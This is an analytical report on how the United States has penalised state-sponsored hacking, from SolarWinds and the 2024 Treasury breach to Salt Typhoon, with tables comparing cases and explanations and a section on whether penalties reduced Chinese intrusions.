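|---|---|---|
| Public attribution, with high confidence | SVR | SolarWinds |
| Technical advisory to network defenders | SVR | The SVR's hacking, including SolarWinds |
| Sanctions on six technology companies | Suppliers to Russian intelligence | Support for Russian state hacking, with SolarWinds as the example |
| Expulsion of ten people | Russian diplomatic mission in Washington | No single cause given |
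| Limits on lending and on buying new state bonds | Central bank, National Wealth Fund and Finance Ministry | Russia's harmful foreign activities in general |
| Sanctions on 32 people and organisations | Agents of Russian influence | Interference in the 2020 election and disinformation |
| Sanctions on eight people and organisations | Russian officials and others in Crimea | The occupation of Crimea |

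Only the attribution and the advisory were mainly about the SVR's hacking. The White House listed them separately, as further responses to SolarWinds, along with a warning that it might restrict technology from companies that store data or develop software in Russia. According to the law firm Steptoe, the advisory described five software flaws that the SVR was exploiting in other companies' products. Defenders who fixed them would have blocked routes the SVR was using at the time, which may have hurt the service more than the public accusation did. Sergei Naryshkin, the SVR's director, denied responsibility in a BBC interview that May and said the accusation flattered him.

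The link between the six companies and SolarWinds is looser. The Treasury said that four had supported the SVR's hacking in some way and that the other two worked for the GRU or the FSB, but it did not say that any of them had taken part in the SolarWinds campaign. It did not have to prove even these links, because Biden's new sanctions order, Executive Order 14024, allowed it to designate any company that operated in Russia's technology sector. Steptoe noted that this power was new and that the Treasury had so far used it only against firms it accused of helping Russian intelligence.

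The United States expelled ten people from Washington, including representatives of Russia's intelligence services. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return and barred eight current and former American officials from entering the country. Both countries lost staff abroad, so Russia's net loss was smaller than the American announcement suggested.

The limits on Russian state debt were the only part of the package directed at the state's finances, and they were mild. From 14 June 2021 American banks could no longer buy new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state or lend it roubles, but they could still buy the same bonds on the secondary market from a Russian or European bank. Earlier sanctions over Russia's use of chemical weapons had already barred them from buying new bonds in dollars and other foreign currencies directly from the state. For these reasons, the law firm Steptoe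 expected the new limits to have little effect. It thought the administration wanted to send a strong signal without doing heavy economic damage, and had left room for better relations. Biden had proposed a summit to Putin two days before the sanctions were announced.

The White House also said that the directive allowed it to expand the debt sanctions later. The threat of tougher limits may have mattered more than the limits themselves. But the order tied that threat to whether Russia continued or escalated a long list of activities, from election interference to corruption and attacks on dissidents. A Russian official could not have told from the order how much Russia would avoid in further sanctions if the SVR gave up one kind of hacking.

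Some of the response may have been secret. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said before the announcement that the United States would use tools "seen and unseen." The administration also said it was using diplomatic, military and intelligence channels to deal with reports that Russia had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops. Nobody outside government can say how far any secret measures were a response to SolarWinds.

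### Whether the April 2021 package punished spying on the government

The White House gave two reasons for treating SolarWinds as more than routine spying. It cited the scale of a hack that gave the SVR the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems worldwide, and the "undue burden on the mostly private sector victims," who had to pay for the clean-up. Its explanation did not mention the federal agencies, although the Treasury's longer announcement listed government networks among the victims.

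When the same group of hackers read unclassified email at the State Department and the White House in 2014, the United States did not even accuse Russia publicly. This suggests that spying on agencies was not enough to bring a penalty, and that the United States imposed one in 2021 because companies were also affected. The comparison isn't conclusive, because relations with Russia had become much worse in between and a new president wanted to look firmer than his predecessor. But the administration's own reasons also support this explanation. It objected to how the SVR had reached the agencies, and its stated grounds would not have covered a break-in at the Treasury alone.

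Critics thought even this went too far. Jack Goldsmith, who had warned against retaliation over OPM, argued in December 2020 that the United States had no principled basis for complaint because it hacks foreign government networks on a huge scale itself. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, and his colleague Ian Ward pointed out in March 2021 that the SVR had shown some restraint by picking its targets and disabling the backdoor elsewhere. They contrasted this with the Exchange campaign, in which Chinese hackers left thousands of servers open to criminals. Steptoe reported considerable controversy over where to draw the line, since many people would regard SolarWinds as a traditional intelligence operation.

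Defenders of the sanctions replied that the method mattered more than the purpose. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote soon after the discovery that this was not "espionage as usual," because the SVR had put the technology supply chain at risk to benefit one country's intelligence agency. Customers who stop trusting updates will delay installing them, and criminals will exploit flaws the updates would have fixed.

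The argument from scale is weaker than it seems, because the figure of 16,000 counts the systems that the SVR could have entered, not those it chose to spy on. A spy with an administrator's password can also nearly always do damage, and the White House had no public evidence that the SVR meant to disrupt anything. But a victim that finds a backdoor can't tell what the intruder intends, so it has to prepare for the worst.

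Whatever Russia intended, thousands of organisations had to search their networks and sometimes rebuild them, whether or not the SVR had any interest in them. Russia could have spied on the nine agencies without causing that expense. The United States could demand that Russia spare other organisations this burden without giving up its own political espionage. Snowden disclosed documents showing that the NSA intercepted shipments of American network equipment and planted surveillance tools in it. That is also a supply-chain attack, but the NSA altered equipment on its way to chosen targets instead of sending a backdoor to every customer.

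The United States has never promised to refrain from indiscriminate supply-chain attacks, however, and the White House announced no general rule in April 2021. It offered foreign policymakers a course on attributing cyber incidents and further supported the voluntary norms that governments had negotiated at the United Nations. A foreign intelligence service would have had to infer from the penalty what the United States would not tolerate. It could reasonably have concluded that it could keep spying on American agencies as long as it did not inconvenience thousands of companies.

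### The breach of the Treasury and the case against Yin and Zhou

Harm to companies is a much weaker explanation for the Treasury's response to its own breach. In late 2024 Chinese hackers stole a security key from BeyondTrust, which provided remote technical support to the department, and used it to reach employees' computers. Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* reported that they got into thousands of files on hundreds of computers, including one used by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. According to press reports, their targets included OFAC itself. Any foreign government would like to know whom OFAC plans to sanction next, and spying to find out is ordinary political espionage.

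BeyondTrust alerted the Treasury to the breach on 8 December 2024. Forty days later, on 17 January 2025, OFAC sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai who it said was affiliated with the Ministry of State Security and associated with the breach. It used the clause on unauthorised access that Biden had added to the sanctions order the day before, and the Treasury might have struggled to sanction him under the earlier wording.

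Adewale Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, said the department would hold accountable hackers who target Americans, their companies and their government, including those "who have targeted the Treasury Department specifically." This is the closest any case in the public record comes to an open penalty for spying on a federal agency. The department did not need to cite a commercial motive or thousands of private victims. But it penalized only one hacker, who probably had little money within American reach, and not the ministry he allegedly served. The outgoing administration also had only three days left, so it would not have to deal with China's reaction.

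The new administration continued the case, and on 5 March 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker, and his company, Shanghai Heiying, which had once employed Yin. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* reports that Zhou sold stolen data and access to hacked networks, some of which Yin supplied. In 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list of intelligence requirements that covered telecommunications and border-crossing records, as well as data on public servants, journalists and religious researchers. The Treasury concluded that the list almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence. Early in 2021 Zhou brokered a sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor with a security clearance.

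Zhou owned most of Shanghai Heiying, so sanctioning him alone would have barred Americans from dealing with it. By naming the company too, the Treasury saved banks from having to find out who owned it and told other customers that it had employed several known hackers.

On the same day, the Justice Department unsealed indictments against both men and announced that it had seized four domains, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in State-Backed Hacking Operations* (2025). The State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either man. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described the alleged crimes as a for-profit campaign against targets including technology companies, think tanks, defence contractors, health care systems and the Treasury. A spokesman for China's embassy called the allegations a smear.

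The charges make it harder to say how much of the March penalty was for spying on the government. The Treasury listed companies, a university health system and a county government as notable victims of the two men's partnership. It mentioned its own breach separately, as something Yin had been involved in. The United States penalized Zhou mainly for selling data from other victims. The January sanctions on Yin are therefore better evidence than the March package that the United States will sometimes punish political espionage against its agencies.

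Yin and Zhou were part of a longer run of Treasury action against China's contractor hackers.

| Date | Target | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024 | Wuhan Xiaoruizhi and two employees | Hacking by the group APT31 |
| 10 December 2024 | Sichuan Silence and one employee | Breaking into firewalls |
| 3 January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group | Supporting the group Flax Typhoon |
| 17 January 2025 | Yin Kecheng | The Treasury breach |
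| 17 January 2025 | Sichuan Juxinhe | Breaking into telecommunications companies |
| 5 March 2025 | Zhou Shuai and Shanghai Heiying | Selling stolen data and access |

All are private firms or people who worked for or with them. The Treasury has not used the order against the Ministry of State Security or the PLA, although it sanctioned the GRU and the FSB in 2016.

### Salt Typhoon and the sanctions held back in 2025

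The Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that it says has been active since at least 2019. The group broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected calls and data from senior political figures, including Donald Trump before he returned to office. It also reached the platforms that handle wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Such requests could show China which of its agents the FBI was watching.

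The victims were companies, but most of what is known about the hackers' interests suggests political espionage. The Treasury nevertheless designated Juxinhe under the order's provision on harm to critical infrastructure, not the clause on unauthorised access that it used for Yin the same day. Phones kept working, so the Treasury seems to have counted secret eavesdropping as compromising a network's services. This let it present the campaign as an attack on infrastructure, and it stressed how much the companies would have to spend on repairs. The White House had made a similar case against Russia over SolarWinds.

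Juxinhe was also one of the three Chinese firms that the United States and its allies named in their advisory of August 2025. The sanctions did not cover the Ministry of State Security, which allegedly ran the campaign. The Financial Times, citing several American officials and others familiar with the matter, reported that American officials had been planning to sanction the ministry but halted the plan to protect a trade truce with China. It added that the administration would not impose major new export controls on China either. Reuters, which relayed the report on 3 December 2025, could not immediately verify it.

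In the truce of 30 October 2025, the United States agreed not to impose a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China agreed to hold off on a licensing system for rare earth exports, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). China dominates the supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons.

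The administration neither confirmed nor denied that it had shelved the sanctions. A Treasury spokesperson declined to comment, and an unnamed official said only that the government wanted good trade relations without compromising national security, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). All of these accounts come from the Financial Times, so they do not corroborate one another. The report is still plausible because it gave a specific motive, officials did not deny it when they easily could have, and the sanctions have not appeared since.

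The Trump administration had imposed no new penalty for Salt Typhoon, even though the hackers had reportedly broken into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance. Axios went further and wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to Salt Typhoon or to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on government agencies, which overlooks the August advisory and the March measures against Yin and Zhou. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations. He thought it would be unfortunate if the pause was more than a short-term tactic.

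It has now lasted a year. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no sanctions on the ministry and no further sanctions over Salt Typhoon. Meanwhile, the Treasury has kept sanctioning other hackers. In August 2026 it sanctioned alleged Iranian hackers as part of a wider economic campaign against Tehran, a week after prosecutors unsealed charges against people linked to the Mabna Institute (Starks, 2026, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*). In September it sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace used by Chinese-speaking criminals (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*).

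The truce has not protected Chinese companies in general either. In July 2026 China accused the United States of misusing its power by blacklisting more than 60 of them despite the goodwill from a May summit, according to *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms* (Seth, 2026). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. The administration has evidently been willing to anger China over some things, but not, so far, by sanctioning its main civilian intelligence service. China could use its rare earths to hurt the United States in return for such a penalty, an option Russia lacked in 2021 and Iran lacks now.

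Congress has concentrated on defence. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in response to Salt Typhoon, which Warner called the worst telecom hack in the country's history. The bill would set up a working group to write voluntary cybersecurity practices for telecommunications companies and create an optional certification, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission had voted to roll back the rules it had adopted because of the same intrusions.

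## What best explains which intrusions drew penalties

The type of victim and US relations with the state responsible best explain how the United States responded to an intrusion. Until 2025, it imposed public penalties almost only when the victims included companies or other private organisations. When it did impose them, its relations with that state strongly affected whether it used sanctions or only criminal charges. Both patterns have exceptions, and the first has become less reliable since the breach of the Treasury.

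The table compares thirteen cases. It omits the intrusions that came to light in late 2026, because officials have had little time to respond to them. The hackers' purposes are partly inferences from what they took.

| Case | State | Victims | Purpose | Method | Open response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 61398, 2006–14 | China | Five companies and a union | Commercial | Spearphishing | Charges | 2 to 6 years after the main thefts |
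| State Department and White House, 2014 | Russia | Agencies | Political | Entry into unclassified networks | None | – |
| OPM, found in 2015 | China | Agency | Political | Bulk copying of files | None | – |
| Anthem, 2014–15 | China, though the indictment did not accuse the state | Health insurer | Probably political | Backdoors and bulk copying | Charges | 4 years after the theft |
| Yahoo, 2014–16 | Russia | Email company | Mainly political | Break-ins to email accounts | Charges and one arrest | 2 to 3 years after it began |
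| 2016 election | Russia | Party organisations | Political, then interference | Theft and release of emails | Sanctions and expulsions, later charges | Under a year |
| Equifax, 2017 | China | Credit agency | Probably political | Software flaw and bulk copying | Charges | 2½ years after the theft |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Nine agencies and about 100 companies | Political | Infected software update | Attribution, sanctions and expulsions | 4 months after discovery |
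| Microsoft Exchange, 2020–21 | China | More than 12,700 American organisations | Mixed | Software flaws | Attribution, later charges | 4 months to attribution, 4 years to charges |
| Officials' email, 2023 | China | Agencies | Political | Break-in to Microsoft's email service | None | – |
| Salt Typhoon, from 2019 | China | Telecommunications companies | Mainly political | Long-term access to networks | Sanctions on one contractor | 2 months after attribution |
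| Treasury, 2024 | China | Agency | Political | Key stolen from a supplier | Sanctions on one hacker, later charges | 40 days after discovery |
| QTFY, 2018–26 | China | Companies and agencies | Mixed | Scanning and botnets | Seizure of domains | Up to 8 years after the first attacks |

All nine cases with private victims drew some open response, but three of the four that hit only government agencies drew none. With so few cases, one or two different outcomes would change this pattern. The entries marked "None" are also the least certain, because the United States may have retaliated in secret. Secret retaliation may be more likely when the victim is an agency, since no company is then pressing for public action. If so, the table overstates how much more the United States does when companies are hit.

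### Larger counts of charges and accusations

Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, coded the public indictments that explicitly tied hackers to a foreign state. A few sentences in the article give the total as fourteen, but the tables list fifteen: five Chinese, four Russian, four Iranian and two North Korean. One indictment can count in several rows below. (Machtiger's own terms for political and commercial espionage are "traditional" and "economic" espionage.)

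| Feature | Category | Indictments out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Private organisation in the United States | 14 |
| | Private organisation abroad | 9 |
| | US government body or its employees | 6 |
| | Foreign government | 4 |
| Goal | Commercial espionage | 11 |
| | Political espionage | 10 |
| | Disruption other than election interference | 5 |
| | Direct financial gain | 4 |
| | Election interference | 2 |
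| | Counterintelligence and internal security | 2 |
| Hackers | Contractors and others working for a state | 8 |
| | Military personnel | 6 |
| | Intelligence officers | 4 |
| | Other government employees | 1 |

Only one of the indictments, from February 2019, involved no private American target, and it is also the only one in which the hackers' sole goal was political espionage. It accused four Iranians of trying to hack American intelligence employees with help from Monica Witt, a former Air Force counterintelligence officer who had defected. The Treasury sanctioned three of the four that month and had already sanctioned the fourth for hacking the television network HBO. So the United States had punished spying on its own personnel before 2025. But the hackers targeted individual employees, not an agency's network, and the case centred on an American accused of betraying her colleagues.

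Six indictments mention American government targets, but the government's losses did not necessarily prompt the charges. In a Chinese case from 2020, the government target was an Energy Department facility in Washington state, where the hackers did only minor reconnaissance. Machtiger suspects that prosecutors mentioned it mainly to establish that they could bring the case in their district. The tables omit the 2018 APT10 indictment, which alleged thefts from NASA and the Navy and would raise the count to seven.

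The figures on goals are less reliable than those on targets. Machtiger classified the cases without a second person to check them, and counted any theft of commercially useful information as commercial espionage. The Equifax case therefore falls into both categories. Prosecutors charged economic espionage or trade secret theft in only five of the eleven commercial cases.

Hinck and Maurer used a looser test, including online influence operations and hackers with only a suspected link to a state. Their 24 sets of charges run to early 2019 and contain 195 counts. Seven sets concern China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Only eight of the 24 concern the theft of intellectual property, so prosecutors were already pursuing much more than commercial espionage.

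Hinck and Maurer found only two sets of charges for attacks on critical infrastructure, whereas Machtiger found targets in critical sectors in 13 of the 15 indictments. The findings differ because Machtiger counted any victim in one of sixteen official sectors, which are broad enough to include universities. That definition covers nearly every victim, so it can't explain why the United States punished some intrusions and not others.

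The Congressional Research Service bases its list of state hacking campaigns on accusations instead of penalties. The list, updated in May 2026, contains 47 campaigns against American targets: 16 Chinese, 14 Russian, 11 Iranian and 6 North Korean. It draws on the websites of five government bodies and still omits the breach of the Office of Personnel Management.

All three collections start from cases in which the United States charged or accused somebody, so they cannot show how often it did nothing. As a rough total, Machtiger cites a Council on Foreign Relations database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. The database attributes 71 to China, 32 to Iran, 29 to Russia and 13 to North Korea. There was about one indictment for every 14 operations attributed to China, and one for every six to eight attributed to each of the other three states.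 An indictment can cover several operations, so these figures understate how many operations led to charges.

Nearly all the intrusions that drew open penalties had a private victim, but many attacks on companies probably went unpunished. For example, Iranian hackers disabled many computers at Las Vegas Sands, a casino company, and had not been indicted for it when Machtiger wrote.

### Five explanations compared

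The next table tests five explanations against the thirteen cases. For each explanation, it leaves out cases that provide little evidence either way, such as the Exchange attacks in the test of purpose, because their motives were mixed.

| Explanation | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of victim | Penalties only if there are private victims | All but one | Treasury |
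| Purpose | No penalty for political espionage | Unit 61398, State Department, OPM, 2016 election, officials' email | Anthem, Yahoo, Equifax, SolarWinds, Salt Typhoon, Treasury |
| Breadth of harm | Heavier penalties when more organisations suffer | State Department, OPM, SolarWinds | Unit 61398, Exchange, Treasury |
| Relations with the state | Sanctions on hostile states, milder measures against states that can retaliate economically | 2016 election, Equifax, SolarWinds, Exchange, QTFY | State Department, Treasury |
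| Change over time | More penalties in later cases | Salt Typhoon, Treasury | Unit 61398, officials' email |

The type of victim best explains which intrusions drew penalties, but this explanation is also the easiest to confirm because it doesn't predict how heavy the penalty will be. Even a single charge against a hacker who never leaves China counts as a correct prediction. Relations with the offending state help explain which penalty the United States chose.

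### Type of victim

The thefts of personal data from OPM, Anthem and Equifax allow the closest comparison. In each case, Chinese hackers took millions of people's records, which an intelligence service could have used. Prosecutors charged hackers over the Anthem and Equifax thefts but not over OPM. When Attorney General Barr announced the Equifax charges in February 2020, he also blamed China for the OPM theft, so better relations with China in 2015 can't fully explain the lack of charges over OPM.

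The Anthem breach is weaker evidence because the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, though the Congressional Research Service notes that officials have since suggested China directed the theft.

Russian spying on American officials also led to charges when it went through a company's servers, but not when it went through the officials' own agencies. The 2014 intrusions into the State Department's and White House's networks led to no charges. That same year, Russia's FSB began a campaign that breached 500 million Yahoo accounts. According to Machtiger, the FSB wanted the messages of Russian journalists and politicians, and the hackers also went after American diplomatic, military and White House personnel. In March 2017 prosecutors announced charges against two FSB officers and two criminal hackers. Canada arrested one of the hackers, Karim Baratov, and an American court sentenced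 him to five years in prison.

The Yahoo case differed in other ways too. One of the criminal hackers used the break-in to steal credit card and gift card details, which made it look more like ordinary crime. The FSB was also easier to catch than the SVR. Machtiger found no indictment of SVR hackers and suggests they may be too stealthy for prosecutors to build a case. Officials may also have decided that disrupting spies' work is a better way to fight them than revealing evidence against them.

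It is hard to say why it matters whether the victim is a company or a government agency. A company can demand action, and its employees can testify in court. An agency may have to protect classified evidence, and American spies probably hack its counterpart abroad. These differences usually occur together, so the cases can't show which one leads officials to hold back when an agency is hacked.

The Treasury breach is the main exception. On 17 January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned one hacker, Yin Kecheng, over the breach of its own computers, and one contractor, Sichuan Juxinhe, over Salt Typhoon. The penalties appear similar even though the victim was an agency in the first case and the victims were mostly companies in the second.

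The Treasury is an unusual victim, though, because it also decides whom to sanction. OPM had no such power, and neither did the State and Commerce Departments when Chinese hackers read their officials' email in 2023. The Treasury breach may therefore show more about how the Treasury responds to an attack on itself than about how the government responds to attacks on its agencies.

### Purpose

In six of the thirteen cases, the United States penalized espionage that was mainly or probably political, although American officials have long said that they object to commercial theft and accept political spying. The purpose of the intrusion therefore doesn't explain the penalties in those six cases. Purpose is easy to confuse with the type of victim as an explanation, because the victims of commercial espionage are usually companies.

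Salt Typhoon distinguishes explanations based on the victim from those based on the purpose, because its victims were mostly companies but its purpose was mainly political. The hackers also entered the network of a US state's Army National Guard, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). The Treasury sanctioned Juxinhe over the hacks, which it would not have done if purpose had decided the matter.

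Penalties may depend more on what a state does with stolen information than on why it wanted it, as the White House suggested when it contrasted the OPM hack with the 2016 election. Hinck and Maurer likewise think the OPM hack led to no charges partly because the hackers released none of the files. But this explanation doesn't fit Salt Typhoon, where officials objected to secret eavesdropping.

An intrusion's purpose may still affect how officials justify a penalty. They stressed the costs to companies when they imposed penalties for the SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon intrusions, perhaps because they did not want to condemn political espionage itself.

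### Breadth of harm

An intrusion's breadth can be measured by the number of people or the number of organisations it harms. OPM harmed more than 22 million people, making it one of the largest cases by that measure, but it drew no penalty. Measured by organisations, OPM was a narrow case, which better fits the explanation that broader intrusions draw penalties. Unit 61398 still doesn't fit, because it harmed only six organisations and prosecutors charged five officers.

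The United States responded openly to SolarWinds, which burdened thousands of organisations, but not to the State Department intrusion. This seems to suggest that broader intrusions are more likely to draw penalties. But many of the organisations SolarWinds affected were companies, so the type of victim could also explain the difference, as could the worsening of relations with Russia between the two intrusions.

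SolarWinds and the Exchange attacks are easier to compare because they came to light within three months of each other and the same administration responded to both. The SVR could have spied on more organisations, but the Exchange hackers actually broke into far more. If breadth determined the penalty, the response to the Exchange attacks should have been at least as strong as the response to SolarWinds, but China at first faced only a public accusation.

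The campaign with more known federal government victims also drew the harsher response. Attackers may be less likely to face a penalty when they harm only government agencies, but targeting agencies does not seem to protect attackers who also harm companies.

### Relations with the offending state

The figures below come from *U.S. Should Indict and Sanction Cyber Adversaries* (2019), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The institute counted the people the United States indicted for state-sponsored hacking between 2009 and 2018 and checked how many of them the government also sanctioned.

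| Country | People indicted | People sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24 | 0 |
| Iran | 24 | 24 |
| Russia | 11 | 1 |
| North Korea | 1 | 1 |

The Russian figure is doubtful because FDD records no sanctions on Russian hackers under the first Trump administration, but Machtiger cites a March 2018 Treasury announcement of such sanctions. The Chinese figure is more reliable because Hinck and Maurer's table of charges and accompanying measures also shows no sanctions in any Chinese case.

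A later FDD dataset covers criminals as well as state hackers and excludes thefts that relied almost entirely on physical access or insiders. FDD's *Data Visualization* (2020) found that Washington used indictments almost exclusively against Chinese-backed hackers, but often combined indictments with sanctions against Russians. It also found far fewer measures against North Koreans than against Iranians, even though many experts considered the North Koreans more capable. Hostility towards a state therefore doesn't fully explain which intrusions drew penalties. The United States also has to identify the hackers, which may be harder in a country as closed as North Korea.

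The risk of economic retaliation most likely explains the difference between China and Iran. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions, so the United States had little to lose by adding a few hackers. China could retaliate against American companies. When prosecutors charged the APT10 hackers in December 2018, the Justice Department reportedly also wanted to sanction several Chinese firms. The Treasury objected that this would escalate the trade war, according to press reports cited by Hinck and Maurer. In 2025, the United States reportedly shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security for a similar reason, to protect a trade truce. The two governments extended that truce in September 2026 (Rao, 2026, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*).

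The United States treated Iran and China differently again in August 2026. The Treasury sanctioned five alleged Iranian hackers, four of whom prosecutors had charged the week before (DiMolfetta 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*). Two days later, in the Chinese case, the Justice Department and the FBI seized QTFY's domains but announced no charges or sanctions.

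The Treasury could probably have sanctioned QTFY's employer as well, though prosecutors may have sealed charges. The Iranian sanctions were part of a broader economic campaign against Tehran, whereas the United States was trying to preserve a truce with China, and this difference supports the explanation. The United States has also kept using sanctions against North Korea. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* names ten people and one organisation involved in schemes to place North Koreans in remote jobs at American firms.

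Relations with the other country are much worse at explaining whether the United States acts at all. In 2014 it charged five Chinese officers with stealing from companies but did not publicly accuse Russia of entering the State Department's network, though it had already sanctioned Russia over Ukraine. The type of victim fits those two decisions better. The United States was also willing to sanction Chinese hackers, as it did with Yin and Juxinhe, but not the ministry or the army behind them.

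The sanctions over the 2016 election and those on Yin and Juxinhe all came in the last weeks of an administration, which suggests that officials worry about the diplomatic consequences. The timing of the intrusions also played a part, since the election ended in November 2016 and the Treasury learned of its breach only in December 2024.

### Change over time

The United States has become more willing to penalize state hackers. Hinck and Maurer found that 16 of the 24 sets of charges they studied came in roughly the first two years of the first Trump administration. Since January 2025, the Treasury has also had a clear power to punish break-ins at government agencies even when the hackers have no commercial motive.

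But the trend is uneven. Prosecutors charged members of Unit 61398 in 2014, yet the theft of officials' email in 2023 drew no charges or sanctions. Responses have not become steadily faster, and the delay depends mainly on the kind of penalty. The Treasury sanctioned North Koreans within two months of the Sony attack in 2014 and took 40 days to respond to its own breach ten years later, but the i-Soon charges of 2025 came up to nine years after the hacking.

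Slow prosecutions can make recent cases look less severely punished than older ones. In its list of campaigns, the Congressional Research Service cites a Justice Department announcement, nearly always of charges, for each of the 23 that ended by 2020. For 20 of the 24 that ended later, it cites an advisory or another official statement. This could mean that the United States now prefers to warn defenders, but prosecutors may just need more time. The list also gives only one source for each campaign, so it leaves out the SolarWinds sanctions and the later charges over Exchange.

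Charges can also come years after an intrusion. Hinck and Maurer were puzzled that nobody had been charged over NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, but prosecutors charged six GRU officers over it in October 2020. Charges are less likely over the OPM theft, which was discovered more than eleven years ago, but they remain possible over the 2023 emails.

The intrusions into CIA and FBI systems that came to light in November 2026 are the first serious test of whether the Treasury sanctions marked a lasting change. If China was responsible, the trade truce and the older American habit of tolerating espionage against agencies both make restraint more likely. The only reasons to expect a penalty are the change in the law and the precedent of Yin's designation, and a different administration set that precedent.

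## Whether the penalties changed what attackers did

The best evidence that American pressure changed a state's hacking comes from China. Between 2014 and 2016 the security company FireEye saw Chinese hackers break into far fewer networks. The decline began around the time prosecutors charged the five officers of PLA Unit 61398, and continued through the sanctions threat of 2015 and Xi's promise not to support commercial espionage. But Xi was also reorganising China's armed forces and punishing corruption in those years, which could also have reduced the hacking.

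### The fall in Chinese intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye found 262 break-ins to victims' networks by these groups, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a repost of a press report. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years.

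FireEye linked groups to China by clues such as their tools, targets, working hours and language settings. Its data came from break-ins it had investigated, networks it monitored for clients and its own products, so the count misses hackers who moved on to organisations that were not its customers, and those nobody noticed. The monthly figures cover "active" compromises, so they appear to count a long break-in in every month it lasted. If so, the figures may have fallen partly because victims were removing intruders sooner.

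The hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One spent months inside an American technology company and gathered files on navigation software, apparently to take them. Navigation software is useful to air forces as well as manufacturers, so even this case does not prove that China broke its promise.

Another security company, CrowdStrike, detected at least seven Chinese attacks on American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the promise, according to Claims Journal's *Sanctions Possible if China Cyberattacks Against U.S. Businesses Don’t Stop*. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said he had not seen "any notable decline." This is compatible with FireEye's findings, because most of the decline FireEye found came before the promise.

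### What else could explain the fall

The decline began more than a year before Xi's promise, so the promise cannot have started it. But FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi visited Washington, and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

The American charges of May 2014 fit the timing better, and so does an arrest the following month. Canada detained Su Bin, a Chinese national in the aerospace business, at the United States' request. He had told Chinese military hackers which files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter to steal. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers. That is plausible because, unlike the officers, Su was in custody.

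Xi's military reforms are the main rival explanation. He had been centralising control of China's hacking since taking power in late 2012, and in February 2014 he set up and led a new body for internet security. The largest change, the creation of the Strategic Support Force, came at the end of 2015, after much of the decline, but preparations for it may have disrupted the PLA's hacking units earlier.

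The anti-corruption campaign could have reduced commercial theft in particular. Some military hackers may have used the state's computers to steal for private clients in their spare time. If Xi stopped them for misusing state resources, American companies would have benefited even if American complaints had not influenced him.

Chinese hacking work also moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers in the United States reported that Chinese theft of trade secrets was rising again, and some attributed the rise to this move. If they are right, the quiet period was partly a gap between the army winding down its work and the ministry taking over.

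The hackers may have become harder to detect. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argue that better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelancers explain the apparent slowdown in Chinese hacking better than the 2015 agreement does. FireEye's evidence gives this limited support. One group replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were harder to detect. Another group changed nothing and kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. A third stopped breaking into American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used American servers.

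Such uneven behaviour does not look like the result of a single order from Beijing. FireEye credited a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure of the hacking and American pressure, without saying how much each contributed. American pressure probably contributed, given the timing, but Xi may also have promised Obama a change he was already making for his own reasons.

### The Sony sanctions and the promise of 2015

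In November 2015, John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that the sanctions on North Korea over the Sony hack had helped drive the agreement with China, Claims Journal reported.

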